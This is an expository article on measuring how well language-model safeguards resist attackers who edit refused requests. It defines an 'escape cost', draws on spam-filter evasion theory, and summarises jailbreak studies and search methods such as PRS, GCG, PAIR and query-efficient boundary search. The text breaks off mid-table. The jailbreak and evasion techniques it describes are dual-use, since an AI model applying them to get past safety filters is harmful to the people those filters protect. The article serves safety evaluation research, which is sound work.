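# How well language-model safeguards withstand attackers who look for the smallest change that gets through

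## Safeguards, and attackers who edit until one lets them through

A large language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. Some of what it learned could help a person commit fraud or hurt somebody, so developers add safeguards, meaning anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Some users try to get past these safeguards, and a request that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Attackers often start with a request that the safeguard refused, then change words or sentences until it gets through.

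The robustness of a safeguard depends largely on how much an attacker has to change to get through and how much work it takes to find that change. Researchers asked the same questions about spam filters more than twenty years ago, and much of the thinking still comes from that work.

### Safety tuning and guard models

Safety tuning trains a language model, after its main training, to refuse harmful requests. *Test-Time Safety Alignment* (2026) lists the usual methods, which developers often combine. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs prompts with good answers and trains the model to make those answers more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and the developer trains the model to give answers that this network scores highly. Direct preference optimisation trains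 the model directly on such comparisons, without the second network.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example answers. In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026), the researchers had an already tuned model, such as Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, analyse how and why each of a set of prompts was harmful. They then trained the untuned version of the same model to produce those analyses. They discarded empty and malformed answers and audited samples from each category of harm, since a model can write an unsafe answer even when asked for a safe one. The model learns from the examples rather than from written rules, and it can generalise well or badly to requests the examples don't cover.

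A guard model is a separate classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a guard can examine the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. A guard on the prompt runs before the model writes anything, and the operator can use its label to block the request, log it or send it for review. Meta's Llama Guard, a language model that checks text against a list of hazard categories, set the pattern for many later guards. *ExpGuard* (2026) notes that the second version of Llama Guard names the hazard category when it labels text unsafe. WildGuard, another guard model, also detects whether a response is a refusal.

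*GLiGuard* (2026) justifies adding a guard by noting that jailbreaks still work on tuned models. The attacker then has to get the same text past both the model and the guard. But the guard is also a trained model, and it makes mistakes that an attacker can find.

### Refusal as classification

A guard model is a classifier by design. A chat model can write anything, but in *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) argue that it can be treated as a classifier too. Tuned models refuse in a small number of stock phrases, so the researchers assume that the first token of a reply already shows whether a refusal is coming. Under this assumption, the model refuses a prompt x exactly when the first token of its reply belongs to V_r, the set of tokens that begin refusals. With random sampling switched off, that token depends only on x, so every possible prompt is either refused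 or answered, and a boundary separates the refused prompts from the answered ones.

Their evidence comes from the models' layers, each of which turns a prompt into a new list of numbers. In the five models they examined, safe and unsafe prompts formed separate clusters, and the separation peaked before the last layer. The team kept only the lower layers, put a small classifier on top and trained it to predict the full model's refusals. With as little as 20% of the architecture, the best of these classifiers agreed with the full model at an F1 score above 80% (F1 penalises both missed refusals and false alarms).

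Llama 2 was among those models, so the result is dated, but later work is consistent with it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a linear classifier, which adds up weighted numbers and compares the total with a threshold, separates harmful from harmless text in the internal states of Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss models. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) uses a linear classifier to predict refusals in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise* (2025) presents a theorem that if a tuning method has a property called alignment consistency, a simple Bayesian classifier computed from the optimally tuned model recovers the true safety label of every prompt. Jailbreaks show that real models fall short of that optimum.

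In these terms, a jailbreak is a false negative, a harmful request on the answered side of the boundary. A harmless request on the refused side is a false positive, usually called over-refusal.

If over-refusal didn't matter, blocking reworded attacks would be easy, since no rewording can get past a model that refuses everything. In *Safety for Whom?*, López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, an open model, to refuse requests for political manipulation. Refusals of such requests rose from 9.47% to 84.75%, and unsafe responses on three broader tests fell from 26.26% to 0.14%. But the model also refused far more safe prompts. Its refusal rate on XSTest, a set of 250 safe prompts with alarming words or topics, rose from 2% to 74%.

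Training on pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one benign on the same topic, repaired much of this kind of damage. On held-out pairs, refusal of the benign prompts fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, though refusal of the harmful ones also fell, from 91.88% to 87.72%.

The boundary between refusing and answering is also gradual. López-Ávila and colleagues treat refusal as a probability between 0 and 1, which changes more gradually than the developer's policy does. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measures a prompt's distance from the boundary as |g(x) − τ|, where g(x) is a classifier's score for the prompt and τ is the threshold for calling it harmful. Harmless prompts that the model began refusing after the researchers' intervention were closer to the threshold than those it kept answering. By the same logic, a harmful request close to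 the threshold needs less change to cross it, which makes small edits worth an attacker's time.

### The attacker's loop

Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot about its crime novels and instructs it never to give away an ending. A reader asks, "Who is the murderer?" and the chatbot politely refuses. It refuses again when the reader asks, "Which character goes to prison?" Then the reader asks which character would have to miss a reunion dinner a year after the last chapter, and the chatbot names the murderer.

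The loop is no more than this. The attacker submits a request, observes what comes back, edits the request and submits it again. An edit can be anything from one changed character to a complete rewording, but it has to keep the purpose. "Who is the detective?" would pass at once and leave the reader none the wiser. The escape cost is the cost of the cheapest edit that passes the safeguard and still keeps the purpose. (If the chatbot refused to name the detective, that would be over-refusal.)

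A test also needs a judge to decide whether the reader won. The judge may be a person, a program that looks for stock refusal phrases, or another model. "The butler" is easy to judge, while "I can't spoil it, but do keep an eye on the staff" is hard, and published instructions for judges differ. *Low-Resource Safety Failures* counts any substantive answer as a non-refusal, even a partial one full of warnings. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) required its human evaluators to mark a reply as a refusal if it looked helpful but withheld the core information.

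Some researchers sort replies into more than two classes. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) has a separate class for indirect refusals, which offer an alternative instead of an answer. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) starts with four grades and merges them into two for its yes-or-no analysis. Guard models also vary. *Bielik Guard* (2026) describes Qwen3Guard, which uses the labels safe, controversial and unsafe. Two classes are therefore a simplification, and where the boundary lies depends partly on who sorts the replies.

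The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeds within a stated budget. If a tester takes 50 novels, allows ten attempts at each and extracts 15 endings, the rate is 30%. With one attempt at each novel, the rate for the same chatbot would probably be lower. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons use rates measured with different budgets, and liken this to comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another. Even with equal budgets, a comparison may still be invalid, because the judge that decides whether an attack succeeded is only a proxy for the tester's real criterion, and often a poor one.

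### What the attacker can see, and whether the attacker adapts

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system. With language models, this mostly means having the weights, the numbers that training produced. Someone with the weights can calculate how a small change to a prompt would shift the chance of a refusal, instead of guessing. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system's internals and works from its responses. NIST calls anything in between gray-box. Query access also varies, since some services return the probabilities of candidate tokens and others return only text.

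Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, complained that researchers used "black box" for very different amounts of access and asked them to state what access they allowed. This matters because an attacker who cannot see inside a closed model can search for attacks on an open one and try them on the closed one. NIST notes that such attacks sometimes transfer.

Tests also differ in whether the attacker responds to the defence. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models against 56 jailbreak techniques, using 4.6 million calls, and ranked the models by attack success rate. The strength of a fixed list like this is that it treats every model alike, but a developer can train against it. Some techniques on a list may well involve searching, but the test is still static if nobody has redesigned them for the safeguard being tested.

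The reader in the example was an adaptive attacker, who chose each question based on the last refusal. Goodfellow attributes the difference to who moves first. If the attacker does, the defender trains on the attacks and usually wins. If the defender moves first and the attacker then reacts, the defender's problem becomes extremely difficult, and he gives this as the main reason it remained unsolved. A low success rate for a list of attacks is therefore rather weak evidence of how well a safeguard withstands an adaptive attacker.

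### How long a safeguard holds still

The publisher's chatbot did not change between one question and the next, and real safeguards mostly do not either. An attacker can try an edit and see the result in seconds. To respond, the developer has to notice the failure, collect and label examples, retrain, check that the new version does not refuse too much, and ship it. Until then, everyone faces the same safeguard. Game theorists model this as a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower responds to it. Goodfellow points out that the attacker also needs to find only one input that the safeguard gets wrong, and can then send it repeatedly. An average error rate on ordinary traffic does not reflect this advantage.

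After releasing a model's weights, the developer can publish a better version but cannot change the copies people have already downloaded. An attacker can keep searching one of those copies for an edit that gets through, limited only by time and computing power. NIST also describes attacks that remove a model's refusals by further training, so editing the request may not be the easiest method for an attacker who has the weights.

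A developer can change a hosted service at any time, because users reach it only through the developer's servers. It is harder to say how often this happens. *BELLS-O* (2026), which compares systems that people use to supervise language models, tested both gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 and gpt-5.4-2026-03-05. If the researchers ran both at about the same time, the older model was still available about seven months after the date in its name. But a dated name fixes only the model, and the operator may still change the guards around it. *BELLS-O* also tested omni-moderation-latest, a kind of name that normally refers to whichever version is current. A reasonable guess is that hosted safeguards often stay the same for months, though an attacker has no guarantee that they will.

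### The origin in spam filtering

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) were the first to treat this contest formally as a game, in *Adversarial Classification*. Their spam filter used naive Bayes, a standard method at the time. It scores each word by how much more common the word is in spam than in ordinary mail, adds up the scores and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. The spammer incurs a penalty for each change and looks for the set of changes with the lowest total penalty that brings the score back under the threshold. The paper calls this set the "minimum cost camouflage". In the main experiments, the spammer lost one point for each word added or replaced and earned 20 points for each spam that got through, so changing more than 20 words was never worthwhile.

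Dalvi and colleagues tried this on messages from a linguistics mailing list, 2,412 of them legitimate and 481 spam. The filter missed 94 of the unaltered spam messages. It missed all 481 when the spammer could add words, and 408 when the spammer could only swap words for synonyms. They then built a filter that anticipated these changes, and the misses fell to 93 and 164 respectively. These results somewhat overstate the recovery, because the filter was built with exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and the spammer had no chance to respond to it. Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, also found fragility on a different collection. When they allowed a spammer one well-chosen word per message, the share of missed spam rose from 0.19 to 0.50 on average, with wide variation between repetitions.

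Dalvi's spammer could see the whole filter. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, thought this unrealistic and gave their spammer only a test account behind the filter. The spammer sends messages to the account and observes which ones arrive. Attackers use the same black-box loop against language models twenty years later. Lowd and Meek defined the minimal adversarial cost as the lowest cost of any message that passes, and asked whether a spammer could get near it with a reasonable number of queries. For filters that add up word scores, with every word equally costly to change, they proved that the spammer can always find a passing message at no more than twice the minimal cost, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

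In practice the search did better than the proof guarantees. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. With a dictionary of 23,000 words, the median disguise changed 23 words against a naive Bayes filter and 10 against a maximum entropy filter, which sets the word scores differently. The median search took 261,000 queries against naive Bayes and 119,000 against maximum entropy, which is impractical by hand but manageable for a script. Using only the 1,000 most common words cut the queries to 25,000 and 10,000, but the disguises grew to 34 and 12 words. These medians leave out the runs in which the search never found a starting point, 16.3% for naive Bayes and 27.6% for maximum entropy, so they somewhat overstate the spammer's success.

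The proof does not carry over to language models, because it relies on scores that add up, and a chat model's boundary has no such simple shape. Attackers also have to preserve the meaning of their request. An advertisement still works with a few stray words at the bottom, but changing one word in a request can turn it into a request for something else.

Lowd and Meek ended by asking how well such a search would work against a filter that changes, and whether what a spammer learned today would still be useful tomorrow. Dalvi and colleagues had already run a small version of that experiment, with filter and spammer taking turns. The retrained filter classified the innocent words the spammer had added in one round as suspicious, so the spammer dropped them, and in the next round the filter classified them as innocent again. This cycle continued without reaching an equilibrium.

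## Escape cost, the cheapest change that gets past a safeguard

Those early papers counted each changed word against the spammer. Researchers can measure a language model's safeguard the same way if they state what counts as a change and what the attacker has to preserve.

### The definition and a small example

Let x be a harmful request and x′ an edited version of it, and write c(x, x′) for the cost of getting from one to the other. The escape cost of x is

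E(x) = min c(x, x′), over every x′ that passes the safeguard and keeps the harmful purpose of x.

If x passes unchanged, the escape cost is zero. If every edit that passes loses the original purpose, there is nothing to minimise over, so it is natural to call the cost infinite.

Suppose a filter scores suspicious words and blocks any text that totals 6 or more. A request contains four such words, which score 3, 2, 2 and 1, so its total is 8. The attacker can replace any of them with a word that scores 0, and each replacement counts as 1 toward the escape cost. Replacing the word that scores 3 brings the total down to 5, so the escape cost is 1.

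But suppose the word that scores 3 names what the attacker wants to know about. Replacing it would get the request through but make it useless, so the attacker must choose from the other three words. The attacker has to replace any two of them, because replacing just one, even a word that scores 2, leaves a total of at least 6. The escape cost is now 2. If both words that score 2 also have to stay, no replacement works and the escape cost is infinite.

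The defender can also raise the escape cost by lowering the threshold. If the filter blocks everything that scores 5 or more, even an attacker who can replace any word needs two replacements. But the filter would then also block every innocent message that scores exactly 5.

"Escape cost" is not a standard term. The closest established concept is Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost, which measures distance from the message the spammer would most like to send. Their definition doesn't require the altered message to still sell anything, so the cost itself has to reflect that loss to the spammer. Lowd and Meek therefore suggest assigning a higher cost to removing the product's name than to removing most other words. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010) also allows an infinite cost for changing a feature that must stay as it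 is. Assigning an infinite cost to changing the word that scores 3 has the same effect as forbidding the change.

### Who decides whether the purpose survived

Anyone can check an edit against a list of essential words, but free text has no such list, so researchers usually check the model's reply instead. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, write this check as J(M(x′), x) = 1, where M(x′) is the model's reply to the edited request x′ and J is a judge that compares the reply with the original request x. A refusal fails the check, and so does a helpful answer to a different question.

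The escape cost depends on the judge that decides whether an edit succeeded. A more lenient judge counts more edits as successes, which can lower the measured cost but not raise it, and a stricter judge has the opposite effect. Boreiko and colleagues labelled 2,000 replies by hand and compared several automatic judges with their labels. The judge they chose for their main experiments was right 92% of the time but missed 18% of the real successes. Another widely used judge missed 42%, and the original Llama Guard missed 52%.

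The same problem affects tests of much newer models. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Franco ran automated attacks on three Anthropic models, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, starting from 7,826 harmful requests. Five judge models from different companies examined every apparent success, which counted only if at least four of them confirmed it. By that rule, the two kinds of attack that all three models faced succeeded in 5.76% of attempts on Opus 4.8. The same replies give a rate of 10.39% if one judge is enough and 1.37% if all five must agree.

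An earlier version of the study, *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), used a majority vote of three judges and reported an 11.5% success rate for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8. With the revised panel, the rate is 8.5%. One of the original judges had confirmed 99–100% of the cases it reviewed, so nearly every case needed only one of the other two votes to reach a majority.

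Franco also read a sample of Fable 5.1's confirmed replies and found that about a fifth opened like a refusal or a lesson and then supplied the harmful content. A judge that reads only the opening would count these as failed attacks. They also cast doubt on Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' assumption that the first token of a reply shows whether the model will refuse.

### What to charge for

The simplest cost is a count of the characters or tokens that differ. Nelson and colleagues use a weighted version. They describe a message by D numbers, called features, such as how often each word occurs, and charge

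A(x′) = c₁|x′₁ − x₁| + … + c_D|x′_D − x_D|,

so every feature has its own price per unit of change. Anyone can compute this and get the same answer, and the mathematics is convenient.

The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, though. Changing one letter turns "Who is the murderer?" into "Who is the murdered?", which has a different answer. The question about the missed reunion dinner shares hardly a word with the original but has the same answer. Pixel distances have a similar problem in image research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) note that shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible, yet most of the standard distances count it as a large change.

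A distance in meaning would give the right answer to both of these questions. The closest idea in Gilmer and colleagues' work is the content-preserving change, where the attacker may make any change that preserves the content. That is a yes-or-no condition, and turning it into a distance requires a way to score how similar two texts are. The obvious choice is another neural network, which an attacker may also be able to fool. The definition of escape cost also requires the purpose to stay the same, so a distance in meaning would mainly measure what the attacker adds around that purpose, such as an invented profession or a fictional setting.

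Escape cost can also measure how strange the edited text is, regardless of how far it is from the original. Some automated attacks append strings that no ordinary person would type. A filter can look for such strings, and an attacker who has to avoid them has fewer edits to choose from.

### The N-gram threat model

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker may do. In the one Boreiko and colleagues propose, the attacker may send any text that is not too improbable. An N-gram is a run of N tokens, and they use bigrams, which are pairs. They counted the pairs in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text, using about a trillion tokens. The probability that token w follows token v is

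P(w | v) = C(v, w) / C(v),

where C(v, w) is the number of times the pair occurs and C(v) is the number of times v occurs. They add one to the count of every pair, so that a pair missing from the collection is very improbable rather than impossible.

Perplexity measures how strange a piece of text is. A window of eight tokens has seven pairs of adjacent tokens, and its perplexity is the seventh root of the product of the seven values of 1/P, where P is the probability that the second token in a pair follows the first. If P is 1 in 100 for every pair, the perplexity is 100. If P drops to one in a billion for one pair, the perplexity rises only to 1,000, because the root averages that pair with the other six.

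Boreiko and colleagues set the perplexity limit at 38,276, which 99.9% of the real text in their collection satisfies. The window slides along the request, and the request is admissible if the perplexity stays under the limit in every position. A long string of gibberish will break this rule, but one odd pair rarely will. In terms of escape cost, c is the highest perplexity in any window of x′, and the experiment measures how many requests have an escape cost below 38,276.

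Earlier filters used a large language model to estimate perplexity. Boreiko and colleagues preferred a table of pairs because it gives a text the same score whichever model is under attack. Anyone can also look up which pair made a text score badly.

They tested ten open models on 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public dataset, and gave every model the cautious system prompt written for Llama 2. They first ran five known attacks without the filter, then adapted each attack to search only text that the filter would pass.

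| Attack | Kind of search | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRS | random search over tokens | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | token search guided by the model's weights | 28% | 24% |
| AutoDAN | prompts evolved with a language model's help | 22% | 19% |
| PAIR | rewriting by a second language model | 13% | 13% |
| BEAST | search over likely continuations | 10% | 10% |

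The filter cut success to effectively zero for the original versions of PRS and GCG, which took no account of it. Versions adapted to the filter regained most of that success. Requiring readable text was a fairly mild restriction on a good search, and adapted PRS still did far better than attacks designed to produce readable text. Even after adaptation, the filter reduced the success of PRS from 82% to 63% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, but only from 97% to 96% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1.

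A tighter limit helped more, but it also blocked more ordinary text. When the researchers lowered the limit until it rejected 5% of real text, PRS struggled to exceed 25% on that Llama 2 model in a smaller test with 50 requests.

The filter also has trouble with languages other than English. Boreiko and colleagues translated the HarmBench requests and tested them at the 99.9% setting. The filter rejected 0.3% of the English originals, 29% of the German versions and 68.7% of the Finnish ones, but none of the Chinese or Korean ones. A plainly worded request in Finnish would therefore appear to have a high escape cost, even though nobody has disguised it. What the filter treats as strange depends on what Dolma contains, and Dolma is officially an English collection.

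These results concern small open models from 2023 and 2024. Against the hosted models in Franco's study, fixed disguises such as encodings and ciphers succeeded in only 0.17% of attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. But Franco's attackers saw only the text of the replies, and none ran an adaptive token search like PRS, so the study doesn't show how well that kind of search would work against current models.

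### Upper bounds from attacks, lower bounds from proofs

Suppose the attacker in the word-score example can replace any word and replaces both words that score 2. The total drops to 4 and the request passes. This took two replacements, so the escape cost is at most 2. It is actually 1, but the attacker can't tell that from this success. Every successful attack gives an upper bound on the escape cost, which a better attack may later lower.

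A failed attack gives no bound on the escape cost, since the search may have missed an edit that works. A lower bound needs an argument that covers every edit up to some cost. When the word that scores 3 has to stay, the defender can get a lower bound by editing each of the other three words in turn. All three attempts fail, so the escape cost is more than 1.

Testing every possible edit soon becomes impossible. A 20-word request with 10,000 candidate replacements for each word has 200,000 versions that differ in one word and about 19 billion that differ in two. For all but the smallest edits, a lower bound on escape cost therefore requires a certificate, which is a proof that no edit of a stated kind and size can succeed.

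A proof of a lower bound can ignore whether an edit keeps the request's purpose. If no edit of cost 1 passes the safeguard, then none passes while keeping the purpose, so the bound holds, though it may be looser than necessary. An attack establishes an upper bound only if the edited request keeps its purpose, so the bound is invalid if the judge was wrong about that.

Upper and lower bounds on the escape cost show how far an attack could be from the minimum. If a six-word edit is known to work, and the escape cost is proven to be at least two words, the edit is at most three times the minimum size. Nelson and colleagues state this as a lemma and base their search on it.

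Researchers have often mistaken a failed attack for a lower bound on escape cost. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a robustness score from a single search may be well above the defence's true robustness. They count 18 published defences that three earlier papers had shown to be weaker than reported. They also describe a warning sign called hardness inversion, where a defence appears to do better against a more powerful attacker. A powerful attacker can always imitate a weaker one, so this result means that the stronger attack missed changes that would have worked.

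### Why the average hides the cheap escapes

Each request has its own escape cost, and averaging these costs can hide the requests that most easily get past a safeguard. Suppose safeguard A has an escape cost of 5 on each of ten requests, while safeguard B has a cost of 1 on two of them and 6 on the other eight. Both average 5, but an attacker limited to two changes gets nothing past A and two requests past B. If any request has an infinite escape cost, the average is infinite too, whatever the other costs are.

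An evaluation is more informative if it reports F(t), the share of requests whose escape cost is at most t, for several values of t. The attack success rate at a limit of t estimates F(t) from below, since a better search might have succeeded on more requests. Boreiko and colleagues measured a few points on such a curve by testing with looser and tighter perplexity limits.

The curve starts at F(0), the share of harmful requests that pass unchanged. Gilmer and colleagues call the corresponding strategy the test set attack, in which the attacker submits an ordinary input and hopes the classifier gets it wrong. Many of the image defences they reviewed made small changes harder to exploit but also raised the error rate on unchanged inputs, so an attacker who changes nothing would do better against such a defence than against no defence.

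Franco's results suggest that escape costs vary widely for language models as well. For the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the overall success rate on Fable 5.1 was 8.19%, but it was 45.6% for requests about psychological manipulation and close to zero for several other topics. Attacks requesting software exploits succeeded 21.9% of the time on Opus 4.8 and never on either Fable model. These are success rates at a fixed level of effort rather than measured escape costs. Even so, differences this large are hard to explain unless escape costs are much lower for some topics than for others, and the average is irrelevant to an attacker interested in only one topic.

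### How quickly an attacker can find a nearly cheapest edit

An escape cost of 1 helps an attacker only if they can find the edit in a reasonable time. Lowd and Meek's factor of two applied to filters that add up scores for words that are either present or absent. For features that can take any value, such as a measured rate, they showed that a spammer can get as close to the minimum cost as desired. *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), by Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, extended this result to a much larger family of classifiers.

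A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as is true of a disc but not a crescent. The theorems cover classifiers for which either the blocked region or the passing region is convex. These include the additive spam filter, for which both regions are convex, and an anomaly detector that accepts only what falls inside a sphere around normal behaviour.

The attacker starts with the request to disguise and another input that already passes the safeguard. They can submit any point in the feature space and see whether it passes. They want an edit that gets the request through at a cost of at most (1 + ε) times the minimum, for an ε they choose.

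Suppose the blocked region is convex. With two features, all the points that cost at most C form a diamond around the original request, and each corner of the diamond changes only one feature. The attacker queries the four corners. If all four are blocked, convexity guarantees that the whole diamond is blocked, so C is a lower bound on the minimum escape cost. If any corner passes, C is an upper bound. The same argument works with D features, where the diamond has 2D corners.

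The attacker then chooses a new C between the current bounds and repeats. Nelson and colleagues use the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two bounds, because the aim is to shrink their ratio. The number of rounds is

L = ⌈log₂( log₂(C⁻/C⁺) / log₂(1 + ε) )⌉,

where C⁺ and C⁻ are the lower and upper bounds at the start and the outer brackets mean rounding up. Suppose the bounds start at 1 and 16 and the attacker wants to be within 10% of the cheapest edit. The ratio falls from 16 to 4, 2, 1.41, 1.19 and 1.09, which takes five rounds. With 1,000 features, each round needs at most 2,000 queries, so 10,000 are enough. Nelson and colleagues also give a refined search whose queries grow more slowly with L, on the order of L + √L·D. They prove that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than the larger of D and L, which here is 1,000.

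If the passing region is convex, checking the corners of the diamond is no longer enough, because the region might cross a side without touching a corner. Nelson and colleagues use a method based on random walks, which succeeds with high probability. The number of queries grows roughly as D⁵, where D is the number of features. That growth is polynomial, so the method counts as efficient in the technical sense, but for 1,000 features D⁵ is 10¹⁵.

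The attacker doesn't have to map the whole boundary in either case. For convex regions in general, doing so can take a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of features. Keeping a classifier's details secret is therefore weaker protection than it might seem, at least within this family.

Safeguards on language models are outside it, partly because the diamond argument relies on changing one feature by any amount, and an attacker can't include a word 0.7 times. In *Classifier Evasion*, a paper on open problems, Nelson and colleagues add that some points in a feature space correspond to no real message, so an attacker who has computed the ideal point may have no way to write it. For words that are simply present or absent, the only result they knew of was Lowd and Meek's factor of two. In that setting, Lowd and Meek also proved that deciding whether a given word can ever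 tip the filter's decision is NP-complete, which means no fast solution is known.

A neural network's regions need not be convex, either. The passing region may consist of many separate parts, and an attacker's queries may all miss one that lies very close to the original request. Nelson and colleagues think efficient search is impossible for such classifiers in general, unless the attacker can exploit something about their structure. The theorems also assume that the classifier gives the same answer every time, but a chat model with random sampling does not.

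The theorems guarantee that an attacker will succeed against certain classifiers, but the others aren't necessarily safe. The islands show that escape cost can be low even when finding the smallest change takes a long search. Lowd and Meek describe an extreme case, a filter that passes only two messages. The spammer already knows the one that is further from the ideal advertisement. The other might differ from the ideal by a single word, but if nothing in the filter's rule indicates where it is, the spammer can find it only by luck or by trying an exponential number of messages.

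### Attackers who have no need of small changes

So far, moving away from x has counted against the attacker, but it is fair to ask why an attacker would care about staying close to x. Someone who wants harmful help is not attached to the first wording of the request.

Gilmer and colleagues made this objection to a large body of work on images, in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would have to keep the change invisible and did not find one. They propose five sets of rules, from strict to loose:

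- The changed input must be indistinguishable from the one the attacker received.
- The attacker may change the input visibly but has to preserve its content.
- Any input will do if it looks genuine to a person.
- Any input will do if it carries the right payload, as spam has to carry an advertisement.
- Anything goes.

Someone who streams a boxing match illegally has to preserve the content, because viewers want to watch that fight, but they won't mind if the picture is oddly cropped. A thief who wants to unlock a stolen phone with a fake face has no picture to preserve. Gilmer and colleagues also consider the popular example of subtly altering a stop sign to fool a self-driving car, and observe that knocking the sign over would be easier.

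They backed the argument with an experiment on handwritten digits. The best defence then available had withstood many attempts to fool it by changing each pixel slightly. The researchers tried two other attacks that left the digits readable. In the first, they changed only the background pixels, by as much as they liked, and the defence failed every time. In the second, they drew straight lines at random across the images. This required no knowledge of the model, and the median attack needed six tries.

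The payload rule is usually the closest match for a person attacking a chat model. The reply has to contain the information the attacker wants, but the request can take any form that produces it. When this rule applies, x is only one of many possible starting points, and staying close to it has no special importance.

Franco's study supports the same conclusion for current models. The fixed disguises nearly always failed, but Franco also tried attacks that present the request differently, for instance by appealing to authority or setting up a hypothetical. The most successful was a search in which an attacking model tries many versions and pursues the promising ones. It succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. A single persuasive rewording, with no search, succeeded on 7.6% of requests to Fable 5.1 but only 0.4% to Fable 5. Franco used a different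 attacking model for Fable 5.1 and regards the size of the gap between the two models as uncertain. Franco concludes that the remaining weakness is "contextual, not lexical", meaning that attackers get through by changing how a request is presented while keeping its purpose.

That interpretation is reasonable, but Franco did not measure how many words the successful edits changed. Many of the successes came at the first step of the search, including 247 of 477 for Fable 5. An early success shows that the attacker needed few attempts, but the edit itself may have been long or short. Adding a new context can also take very few words. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) cites work by Ding and colleagues in which small changes of wording made harmful requests look benign. Franco's study supports the claim that encodings and ciphers no longer achieve much, but it is weaker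 evidence that successful edits have to be large.

Choosing c to suit the attacker can answer most of the objection, since the definition of escape cost leaves c open. If attackers reword freely, c should be low for rewording. If they have no fixed starting point, c can depend on x′ alone, as it does in the N-gram model. Gilmer and colleagues make an exception for work on spam that limits the number of changes, because that limit had a realistic justification. They object to costs that nobody has connected to a real attacker. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, adds that research on small changes can still be useful as basic science about neural networks.

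However, a bound proved for one cost function c need not hold for another. For the handwritten digits, the escape cost was high when c measured the largest change to any pixel, and zero when c ignored changes to background pixels. The same safeguard can look strong or weak depending on c, so an escape cost reported without its cost function means very little.

If the cost function c assigns zero to every rewording that keeps the purpose, the escape cost of any request is either zero or infinite, and the measure only shows whether an escape exists. One very likely does for a model that answers a wide range of questions. To compare two safeguards that can both be beaten, c has to count something the attacker has in limited supply, such as attempts, computing power or a skilled person's time.

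## The defender's commitment as a game

A developer must choose a safeguard before attackers respond to it, and the best choice depends on how they will respond. The developer can use game theory to work out that choice in advance. The exact results in game theory concern classifiers far simpler than a language model, but the reasoning behind them applies more widely.

### Leader, follower and best response

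In a Stackelberg game, the follower's best response is the option that gives the follower the highest payoff against the leader's commitment. The leader can therefore work out the best response to each possible commitment and the payoff the leader would then receive. The commitment with the highest such payoff, together with the best response to it, is a Stackelberg equilibrium.

When two options give the follower the same payoff, the leader has to assume which one the follower will pick. The usual, optimistic assumption is that the follower picks whichever is better for the leader. Game theorists call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium.

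### The strategic classification game

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) applied this to classifiers that people try to game. It opens with the example of school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, but if schools admitted children on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

The leader in their game is the Jury, and the follower is the Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier f, which accepts an input (f = 1) or rejects it (f = −1). The Contestant has an input x, knows f, and may replace x with another input Δ(x) at a cost of c(x, Δ(x)). If h(x) is the correct label of the original input, the payoffs are

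Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x),

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)).

Acceptance is worth 2 more than rejection, since f rises from −1 to 1. A rejected Contestant therefore moves to the accepted input with the lowest cost, provided that cost is less than 2. Likewise, an attacker facing a safeguard edits a request when its escape cost is lower than the value of a successful request.

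The Jury's payoff depends on the original input, so a disguised spam message that gets through counts as an error, however innocent it now looks. If an honest applicant has to change something to get in, the Jury loses nothing because the final decision was correct, and the inconvenience lowers only the Contestant's payoff.

### A worked example with a threshold

Suppose a safeguard gives each text a risk score and blocks it at a score of t or above. The text's author gains 3 units of payoff if it passes and loses 1 for each point they lower its score. To get a blocked text with score s through, the author must lower the score by slightly more than s − t. That is worthwhile only if s is below t + 3, so a threshold of 6 stops only texts that start at 9 or above.

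| Original score | Purpose | Threshold t = 6 | Threshold t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | harmless | passes unchanged | passes after a cut of 0.5 |
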